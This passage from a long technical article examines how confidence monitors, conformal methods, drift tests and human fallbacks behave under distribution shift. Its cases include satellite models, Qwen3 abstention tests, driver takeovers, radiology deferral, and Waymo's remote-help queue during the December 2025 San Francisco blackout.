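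Newer and much larger networks have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested geospatial foundation models, which are trained on large collections of satellite or aerial images and can be adapted to many tasks. They compared 16 image models, including general-purpose ones and a simple baseline, by training a small classifier on each model's features. They added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels. Almost every model became more overconfident as the images got worse.

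The researchers also tested whether the models could avoid errors by declining the 10% of inputs on which they were least confident. The gain in accuracy fell towards zero as the corruption grew. It dropped slightly below zero for the baseline under cloud and for three geospatial models under sensor noise, which means that declining those inputs removed slightly more correct answers than declining 10% at random would have.

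Part of this decline is arithmetic, because a model that is right on 15% of images can raise its accuracy to at most 0.15 / 0.9, or 16.7%, by declining 10% of them, even if every declined output is wrong. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve (eAURC) measures how much worse the confidence ranking is than an ideal one across all answer rates, rather than at a fixed 10% decline rate. Zero is the best score.

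| Cloud level | Average accuracy | Largest possible gain from declining 10% | eAURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 |
| 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 |
| 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 |

The eAURC was about five times higher under heavy cloud, so the confidence ranking had deteriorated. At 15% accuracy, a safe system would need to use its fallback for nearly every image, but an overconfident model would assign most images a confidence above the threshold.

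Lehmann and colleagues found a possible reason in the models' internal features. The geospatial models' features changed less under corruption than those of the general-purpose models, although the geospatial models were no more accurate on the corrupted images. A classifier can't lower its confidence in response to a change that doesn't alter its features. About 14% of the geospatial models' outputs were wrong and highly confident despite a larger than usual shift in features, compared with 6% for the general-purpose models. The evidence is correlational, and one geospatial model with stable features was the least overconfident of all the models.

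The usual fixes did little to improve calibration. After temperature scaling, the geospatial models' average calibration error under moderate cloud was still 0.40. Ensembles helped somewhat, but their members were small classifiers that all used the same features, so their predictions could differ less than those of the separately trained networks in Ovadia and colleagues' study. A Gaussian process, which is a more elaborate classifier, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Choosing the best-calibrated model in advance wouldn't have worked either, because the models' calibration ranking on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud.

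### How conformal guarantees lapse

The conformal guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable. In the earlier distance example, 99 daytime images gave a range of plus or minus 1.8 metres with 90% coverage. If the errors follow a bell curve and are twice as large at night, the same range contains the true distance only about 59% of the time. The rank argument fails because a night-time error tends to be among the largest of the 100.

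Weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. It gives each calibration example a weight,

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which says how much more common such inputs are in operation than in the calibration data. The threshold is the smallest score q for which the calibration examples with scores up to q hold a share of at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new input, whose score is unknown.

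Suppose that 90 of the 99 calibration images are from daytime and nine are from night, and that the car now drives only at night. The daytime images get a weight of zero, and the nine night images and the new image all get equal weight. The nine night images have exactly 90% of the total weight, so the threshold for 90% coverage is the largest of their scores. Eight night images would have only 89%, so no finite threshold would be enough and the method would return an unlimited range, which amounts to no answer. For 95% coverage, it would need at least 19 night images.

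*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods, each with a coverage target of 95%, on seven engineering datasets. When the test data resembled the training data, all four conformal methods had coverage of at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under "hard" shift, where the test conditions were rare or absent in the training data, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an answer.

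The weighted method declined 85% of cases on average under hard shift. The table shows where it answered.

| Prediction | Hard shift | Cases declined | Coverage when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Concrete older than 28 days | 97% | 67% |
| Output of a power plant | Hottest quarter of all hours | 95% | 93% |
| Remaining life of a jet engine | New type of fault | 37% | 97% |
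| Carbon monoxide from a cheap sensor | First winter in service | 68% | 95% |
| Heating load, ship resistance and turbine decay | Beyond the range of the training data | 100% | – |

Coverage stayed close to the target on three of the four datasets where the method answered any cases. The exception was the concrete dataset, where it answered only about eight cases per run. Declining was the right response for the datasets beyond the training range, because the calibration data contained no information about errors there. Better estimates of the weights would not have prevented the method from declining cases. In a test with milder shift, where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights, the method declined 28% of cases using those weights, compared with 26% using estimated ones.

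The jet engine and the air sensor are cases of concept drift, meaning that the relation between input and outcome changed. Their inputs overlapped with the training data, so the method could calculate finite weights and produce an answer, but no weighting of inputs can correct for that change. The good coverage in these two rows is therefore an empirical result on these datasets, and no theorem guarantees it.

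Other methods gave prediction ranges that were too inaccurate or too wide to be useful in a monitor. Models that combine decision trees repeat their last learned value outside the training range. Two of them predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² for buildings with more glazing than any in the training data, when the true average was 25.4, and their prediction ranges almost never contained the true value. A Gaussian process gave ranges that contained the true value for every case in the turbine dataset, but they were twice as wide as the entire range of values in the data.

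Under hard shift, the ensembles' ranges contained the true value only 60% of the time, but wider ranges still tended to go with larger errors (median correlation 0.65). A system could therefore use the width of the range to decide which outputs to send to its fallback first, although it couldn't rely on the ranges themselves. These ensembles consisted of separately trained networks, unlike those in the satellite study.

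Exchangeability can also fail without any shift in conditions. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated one conformal method on measurements from engines that were also in the training data, its coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, and coverage in the worst group fell from 90% to 78%. A car company would have the same problem if it calibrated on frames from the drives it had used for training.

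### What it takes to recalibrate

If engineers can label examples from the new conditions, they can calibrate on those instead. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) tested this in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*. They trained a model to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, then tested it on molecules whose core structures were absent from the training data, varying only the calibration data. With a coverage target of 90%, calibrating on familiar structures gave 84.1% coverage, while calibrating on novel structures gave 90.4%.

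The repair required measurements for 428 novel molecules, and it made the average range 15% wider. It wasn't necessary in a second task, on whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain, where coverage was above 90% with either calibration set.

Recalibration also didn't change which molecules the model would decline, because the method Srivastava and Kassetty used for the first task widens every range by the same amount. The widest ranges still belonged mainly to molecules whose closest relatives in the training data had widely varying values. Once they accounted for this variation, the correlation between range width and novelty fell from 0.18 to 0.07. The model's errors on this task were more closely related to novelty than to that variation, so a model that declines uncertain cases won't necessarily decline unfamiliar ones.

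Medical data show how much the choice of features can matter. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, predicted deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from gene activity in the blood. They used four groups of patients from separate studies, 936 people in total, and tested each model on the group it had not learned from. Against a target of 90%, coverage was 56.4% for a model that used 7,660 individual genes and 91.0% for one that used 50 summary scores for groups of related genes. Calibrating on patients from the new group brought every version's coverage close to 90%.

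The second model is still not useful in a hospital, because its AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. A prediction set that contains both "survives" and "dies" always includes the right answer, so a model can reach 91% coverage by giving that set often. Researchers need to report both how often the guarantee held and how often the model gave a usable answer.

### Certified abstention in language models

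Certified thresholds rest on the same assumption about new data, and they missed their targets on new robot tasks in the study by Podolinsky and colleagues. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested such thresholds on two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, that choose from a list of options, for example to route a customer's message to the right department. They used nine shifted conditions, including new subject areas, changed class frequencies, requests that fitted none of the categories, and reordered or reworded options. With three training runs per model, this gave 27 tests.

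The target was an error rate of at most 10% among answered inputs. A violation is a test in which this rate exceeded 10%.

| Method | Violations, small model | Inputs answered | Violations, larger model | Inputs answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% |
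| Full system, threshold depends on detected shift | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 6 of 27 | 60.1% |
| Conformal sets, answer only if one option remains | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% |

The certification allowed a 10% chance of failure, or about three violations in 27 tests if the guarantee applied. The guarantee doesn't cover unseen shifts, and the tests share many questions, so the violation counts are only descriptive. The conformal sets had many violations partly because they guarantee that the set contains the right option, not that errors among the answered inputs stay below a limit.

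The score made the biggest difference. A probability of 60% means something different with two options than with 77, and the learned score accounted for the number of options and the gap between the top two. Detecting the shift and adjusting the threshold had little effect. A simpler rule did better, with three violations for the small model and two for the larger one. It applied the stricter of two thresholds everywhere, one certified on ordinary data and the other on two example shifts. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after analysing the results, so it needs a new test.

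With a target of 5%, the full system had no violations with either model, but it answered none of the shifted inputs with the small model and only 1.4% of them with the larger one. Because the system almost never acted, the lack of violations is not evidence that it is reliable.

Changing the threshold could not prevent some errors. In two of the new subject areas, even the 5% of decisions with the highest confidence were wrong 30% to 60% of the time on the small model. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, the full system declined only about 40% of the inputs.

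### Tests for drift

A drift test examines a stream of inputs or scores for signs that conditions have changed. One common test, CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would not be alarming on their own:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k),

where z_t measures how far the latest score is above its usual level and k is an allowance for normal variation. If k is 0.5 and each score is 1.5 above normal, the sum rises by 1 per input and passes an alarm limit of 5 on the sixth.

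Saeed and colleagues fed their models streams in which the conditions changed partway through. CUSUM tests on the learned risk score detected new subject areas and unfamiliar requests in 97% to 100% of streams, within 13 inputs on average, but detected none of the changes in class frequency. A test that counted how often each label appeared among the last 50 outputs detected 95% of these changes with the small model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 inputs. In a car, collecting 36 sufficiently different images would take much longer than 3.6 seconds. The label test also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the intended 5%.

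Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm usually reduced the share of streams with too many errors, but the share often remained high. On exam questions from unfamiliar subjects, it fell from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On requests that fitted no category, the small model's share rose from 20% to 38%, because the stricter threshold removed many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

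Conformal test martingales detect distribution shift while limiting the chance of a false alarm. The test converts each new score into a p-value based on its rank among earlier scores. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and makes a series of bets against this even spread. If the data are exchangeable, the bets are fair and the chance of the total ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. A total of 100 is therefore strong evidence of a shift, however long the test has been running.

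The guarantee doesn't cover missed shifts. In *Conformal Blindness*, Szabadváry (2026) constructed a case in which the averages of two bell-shaped variables can move any distance along a particular line without changing the distribution of the scores, so the p-values stay evenly spread and the stake doesn't grow. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) built a similar case with images by selecting handwritten letters that the test did not detect among digits. Both cases were deliberately constructed, but they show that a drift test that raises no alarm provides evidence only against shifts that would alter the score it monitors.

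Another weakness of drift tests is that they respond to harmless changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The detector briefly retrains a copy of the model's final part to stay correct on a small labelled set while contradicting the original model's outputs on the new batch. If the batch resembles the labelled set, these goals conflict, and the copy gets worse on the labelled set. If the batch is very different, the copy can achieve both, so an unusually low error on the labelled set triggers the alarm.

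Across 14 datasets, the detector matched or outperformed 15 others on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. If engineers fix its settings in advance, the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration rounds. With α at 5% and 99 rounds, the limit is 6%. The proof that it detects shifts covers only extreme ones, and its conditions didn't hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers checked them. The detector also needs a batch of inputs, so it is better suited to weekly checks at a hospital than to checking each new image from a car's camera.

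### Comparing the remedies

Every remedy assumes something about the shift.

| Remedy | What it assumes about the shift | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shift detector | It changes features that the detector uses | Alarms for harmless changes |
| Calibration on shifted data | Future conditions will resemble the newly labelled examples | Labels from the new conditions |
| Sequential drift test | It lasts long enough to detect and alters the monitored score | Errors before the alarm |
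| Independent sensor | It doesn't impair both sensors at once | Extra hardware and unnecessary stops |
| Narrower ODD | Designers can name the harmful conditions, and the system can recognise them | Less use of the system |

Adaptive conformal inference, which widens its ranges after each miss, assumes the least about the form of the shift, but it needs prompt outcomes.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on whether the two sensors fail under the same conditions. Suppose a camera and a laser each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. But if all the misses occur in heavy fog, which accounts for 2% of encounters, each sensor misses half of the pedestrians in fog. Even if the sensors fail independently of each other within the fog, both miss the same pedestrian in a quarter of foggy encounters. That is once in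 200 encounters overall, or 50 times as often, although each sensor's own error rate is still 1%.

Narrowing the operational design domain can deal with shifts that input monitors miss. The air sensor in Lawal and colleagues' study became less reliable in December, but for each measurement, at most 1.6% of winter readings were outside the earlier range. A check on the readings alone would have found little wrong, whereas a rule ending the sensor's approval on 30 November would have applied regardless of the readings. To set such a rule, someone would have to suspect beforehand that the sensor might be less reliable in winter.

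Narrowing the ODD also doesn't remove every gap within it. Hodge and colleagues distinguish between parts of the ODD that the training data barely covers, such as a rare traffic sign, and parts where the data was adequate but the network still failed to learn. Excluding poorly covered conditions reduces the first kind of gap but not the second, which engineers have to find by testing the network for errors.

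### Which protections degrade gracefully

Fixed action limits depend least on the input distribution. Software that caps a car's speed at 20 km/h doesn't use the camera image, so it enforces the cap in fog, outside a school and among vehicles that didn't exist when the network was trained. At that speed, the car has about a sixth of the kinetic energy it would have at 50 km/h. The cap may still be too high for an icy hill, where the danger depends on the ice rather than on how unfamiliar the image is to the network.

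Safety filters depend on their physical model and on their information about the current state. If a filter gets its distances from a laser, a change in the appearance of pedestrians does not affect it. A change in grip does, as the wet-road example showed, but engineers can prepare for it by assuming the weakest plausible grip. If the filter instead gets its distances from the camera network, a change in appearance can affect it, and engineers cannot define a comparable worst case for everything a camera might record.

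A confidence trigger is the least reliable of these protections under shift, because the change that causes errors in the network can also cause errors in the monitor. In the racing test, confidence fell at the most dangerous corners only because they also had unfamiliar shapes. Designers can still use confidence to decide when the car may drive faster or closer to its limits, as long as the strictest speed cap and the filter's worst-case assumptions apply even when the score is wrong.

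## Can people serve as the fallback?

When a machine runs out of safe options of its own, it usually hands the problem to a person. For example, the last step of the robot ladder described earlier is to ask someone to take control remotely. How well this works depends largely on how much time the person has and what the machine does in the meantime.

| Arrangement | Example | What the machine does meanwhile | Time available |
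|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate takeover | A driver takes the wheel on a motorway | Keeps driving for a short time | Seconds |
| Deferral to an expert | A radiologist reads the scans that a network passes on | Sets the case aside | Hours or days |
| Remote help | A helper tells a robotaxi whether it may cross a junction | Stays in control, often standing still | Seconds to minutes |

### Taking over at once

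A conditionally automated car drives itself in certain conditions and lets the driver do something else, such as watch a video, but the driver has to take over when the car requests it. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to do so before the car may begin a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

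Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time, but it may be too short for some drivers, who take far longer than average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases with an average of 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times are measured only until the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, when the driver may not yet have the car under control.

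*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured the two stages separately in 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The average total of about seven seconds is within the regulation's ten seconds, but the slowest driver needed 21.2 seconds for the second stage alone.

Faster takeovers aren't necessarily better. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were correlated with harsher acceleration, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations could cause both the quick takeovers and the crashes.

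Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 people in a driving simulator. The car drove at 100 km/h and requested a takeover seven seconds before it would reach a crash ahead. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. They did best when five to six seconds remained after they took control. Adding the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds gives a warning of about eight to nine seconds. A ten-second warning therefore suits an average driver but leaves little spare time for a slow one.

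Some quick takeovers are dangerous because the driver is not paying attention. *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover* reports a simulator experiment in which 18% to 26% of drivers busy with another task took control before looking back at the road, so that for a moment neither the car nor the driver was monitoring traffic. The share fell below 3% when the car prompted drivers to monitor the road before it requested a takeover.

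A car can warn the driver earlier only if it detects the problem earlier, which it often can't do. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before leaving the lane. If a car warns at the slightest doubt, drivers may treat early requests as false alarms and ignore them. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes studies in which drivers managed to brake but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites researchers who recommend that the car stop by itself in some situations without requesting a takeover.

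Over time, people can also lose skills they don't practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate and takes away the routine work that kept their skills fresh. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but many had trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A driver who takes over once a year faces a similar difficulty, since the situations the car cannot handle are likely to be demanding.

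### Passing cases to an expert

A radiologist who reads a difficult scan the next morning doesn't have to react within seconds. The design question is which cases the network should hand over. Chow's rule, described earlier, compares the network's expected error with a fixed penalty for using the fallback. But when the fallback is a person, the penalty depends on how likely that person is to be wrong about the same case.

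Learning to defer takes this into account. Let e_m(x) be the probability that the model is wrong about case x, e_p(x) the probability that the person is wrong about it, and c the cost of the person's time, measured on the same scale as an error. The system passes the case on when

e_m(x) > e_p(x) + c.

Suppose c is 0.01. On a blurred scan, the model has a 30% chance of error and the radiologist 35%, so the model should keep the case despite its low confidence. On another scan, the model has a 10% chance of error and the radiologist 2%, so the radiologist should take it. A rule that deferred every case below 80% confidence would get both wrong, deferring the first scan and leaving the second with the model.

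To learn e_p(x), engineers need past cases that record both the correct answer and the expert's own decision. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, uses such records to learn the confidence scores at which clinicians tend to do better than a diagnostic model. In simulations on past mammograms from a British screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of missed cancers, and would have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. No radiologist worked with the system in these tests, and it did not affect any patient's care.

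The Swedish MASAI trial later tested a related arrangement, in which an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, while in the control group two radiologists read every image. In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported results for almost 106,000 women. The AI group had 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the control group. In 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported on cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which screening might have caught. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, which met the trial's criterion for AI-supported screening being no worse.

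The trial is good evidence that software can direct radiologists' attention to the right images. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the model decided the easy cases alone. The radiologists also saw the system's markings on suspicious areas, which may explain part of the improvement.

An expert's average accuracy can be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases, which tend to be the hardest. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 scans with a 1% error rate and passes the other 100 to a radiologist who is wrong on 5% of scans overall. A planner using that 5% rate might expect 9 + 5 = 14 errors, but if the radiologist is wrong on 20% of the deferred scans, there will be 9 + 20 = 29.

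Deferred cases can also arrive in bulk. A radiologist who reads 100 deferred scans in an eight-hour day has 4.8 minutes for each. If the hospital installs a new scanner whose images differ from the model's training images, the model might defer 400 scans a day. The radiologist must then either read each scan in 1.2 minutes or let the backlog grow by 300 scans a day. A deferral rule trained on the decisions of unhurried radiologists would underestimate e_p(x) for a radiologist working at the faster pace. Engineers could raise c as the queue grows, but the model would then decide more cases itself just when the new images had made it less reliable.

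Experts can lose skill too. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes, such as differences between the patients, may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that measures its doctors' accuracy once and then relies on them as a fallback may be using an outdated figure.

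### Advising a driverless car

Remote help avoids the takeover problem because the machine never stops driving itself. Waymo explains in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its robotaxis request help in ambiguous situations. A helper sends information or a suggested path, usually within seconds, and the car decides whether to use it. The car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an answer arrives. Tesla gives its helpers more control, letting them drive a stranded car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

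A slow answer mainly holds up traffic, since the car can wait, but a wrong answer can be dangerous. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus loading children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a helper a query about whether the bus had active signals. The helper replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Nobody was hurt. The car had been right to stop, and its ability to reject bad advice didn't prevent the mistake.

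How often cars need help is not public. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, refused to give the figure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio works only if few cars need help at once.

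### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a helper to confirm it was safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes these confirmations as a precaution from the company's early days and says they had worked well in smaller outages.

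Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, but by the company's account the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots. It resumed service in most areas the next day.

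The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, so these figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate for dark signals.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so it appears to have counted each stop as a separate car. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in The Voice of San Francisco gave a similar number of cars, which implies that some stalled more than once.

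The authority also counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its own roadside teams or tow trucks carried out 62 retrievals and that emergency workers moved two cars. The city's records suggest that emergency workers moved more than two, since *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists at least four incidents in which they moved stranded robotaxis.

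The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Three of them affected the fire department:

- At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other units through.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
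- A car blocked a fire engine on its way to another fire shortly after 5:30 p.m. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold at 5:53 p.m.

Seven of the 42 incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's management directly.

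The surge in requests at 5 p.m. can't explain the blocked road at the substation more than two and a half hours earlier. The car there may have stopped for an ordinary reason, such as the fire engines around it. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars already on the road still had to finish their trips, find somewhere to park or wait for a tow truck. The agency says it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout. It also expects that its staff left many incidents unrecorded because they had more urgent work.

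Some outside experts initially suspected a different cause, that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the helpers (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo's later filing describes a backlog of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection. Under either explanation, the cars waited for an answer that came late or not at all.

Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and described several changes. It can now alert its cars to a blackout in an area, so that they send fewer requests about dark signals there. A sudden rise in such requests triggers an internal alert. The company also gave its hotline staff more training, introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first and said it could add staff more easily during major incidents.

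City officials also asked for emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, joint exercises, and data on where and for how long cars had stopped. KQED reports that they wanted Waymo's software to act automatically on the city's messages to avoid an emergency scene, but the company would not commit to this at the hearing. Its representatives also declined to say how long stranded cars had blocked traffic, how many helpers there were for each car in operation, or when the company would have more capacity. In January, Waymo had claimed that even the number of stops was confidential, but it published the number three weeks later. People outside the company still cannot tell how long a typical stop lasted.

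### How a few helpers become too few

The average number of busy helpers equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each request takes. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car sends a request once every five hours, and an answer takes 30 seconds. The 200 requests an hour create 6,000 seconds of work, and since an hour has 3,600 seconds, this keeps

6,000 / 3,600 ≈ 1.7 helpers busy.

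The company needs a few more helpers because requests arrive irregularly. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about a minute with two helpers and about a second with four.

During a blackout, a car may reach an unlit traffic light every few streets. If each car requests help every six minutes, the fleet sends 10,000 requests an hour, and answering them promptly would keep about 83 helpers busy. This is fifty times the work before the blackout, although the fleet is no larger and each question is no harder.

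Now suppose the company has 20 helpers on duty, five times as many as it needs on a normal day. Together they answer 40 requests a minute, so answering one request from each of the 1,000 cars takes 25 minutes. A car that would otherwise get an answer every six minutes now gets one every 25 minutes and spends the extra 19 minutes waiting.

| Helpers | Time between requests without a queue | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
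|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 minutes | 19 minutes | 760 |
| 40 | 6 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 520 |
| 20 | 60 minutes | Almost none | Almost none |

Doubling the staff still leaves half the fleet stopped, whereas reducing the requests to one an hour removes the queue. These numbers are invented and can't reproduce what happened in San Francisco, because Waymo hasn't published its request rates, but they suggest why marking a blackout area could help more than hiring. However, if cars request fewer confirmations, people have fewer chances to catch their mistakes. Waymo declined to tell Senator Markey what share of requests led to a change in the car's plan, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the confirmations gave.

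Zoox says in its letter to the senator that it also monitors how busy its helpers are and, if necessary, reduces the number of cars available for rides. This works best if the company acts early, since cars already in the affected area still have to leave it.

### When a whole fleet falls back at once

A Waymo car that is unsure about a dark junction waits a few seconds for advice, which is a sensible precaution. This fallback caused trouble because many cars used it at the same time for the same reason. A safety analysis of a single car would have found little wrong with it.

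Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stranded 0.1% of the time. If the cars get stranded independently, one is stranded on average, and the chance of finding more than ten stranded at a given moment is about one in 100 million. If a shared cause strands them all, the city has 1,000 cars stranded at once for almost nine hours a year. Each car is stranded 0.1% of the time in both cases, so statistics for individual cars would not show the difference.

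A shared cause can also disable the help the cars depend on. In San Francisco, the blackout increased the number of requests, cut power to some of Waymo's facilities and jammed the streets that recovery teams had to use. It also raised emergency calls to the city by about 40%, so dispatchers had less time to wait on the company's hotline.

Similar incidents have occurred in other fleets and from other causes. On 31 March 2026, over a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Local police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). In July 2026, holiday traffic in San Francisco held up Waymo cars until their batteries ran out and they blocked the road (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded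 In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026).

On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Software that recognises a blackout doesn't help a car in deep water, but the smaller fleet probably limited the number of stranded cars.

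Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, engineers and long-standing critics of the robotaxi industry, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that companies should have to meet extra requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More remote helpers would not solve every problem of scale. For example, if each car needs six metres to park, the 829 cars in the blackout area would have needed about five kilometres of free kerb to pull over.

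## What do regulators require, and how is safety argued?

Regulators increasingly expect a monitor, a fallback and a stated operational design domain (ODD), but most of their texts don't specify how reliable these have to be, so developers have to choose and defend their own reliability targets. Many of the texts are also voluntary, so their effect in practice depends on whether an authority accepts compliance with them as evidence when it approves a particular aircraft or car.

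### Aircraft

ASTM F3269, ASTM International's standard for run time assurance, describes an architecture that closely resembles Simplex. The 2017 edition was for drones, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft more generally. In its terms, the advanced controller, which may be a neural network, is a "complex function", and the backup controller is a recovery function. Developers need strong evidence that the monitor, switch and recovery function work, and can then use a complex function backed by weaker evidence. The standard is voluntary. An aviation authority can accept it as a way of complying with a binding rule, but following it doesn't guarantee approval.

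The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) puts more weight on the learned component itself. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, leaving more autonomous systems for later. Developers have to show that their data and training process were sound, which EASA calls learning assurance. They then judge whether the remaining risk calls for extra protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. EASA also expects systems to check whether inputs are inside the operational design domain (ODD) and whether outputs reach a specified level of confidence.

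EASA says the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but the agency can refer to it in an individual certification project. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal consists of detailed specifications and acceptable means of compliance. These are "soft law" even after adoption, so a manufacturer may propose another way of meeting the underlying regulation. EASA planned a second proposal to adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

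### Road vehicles

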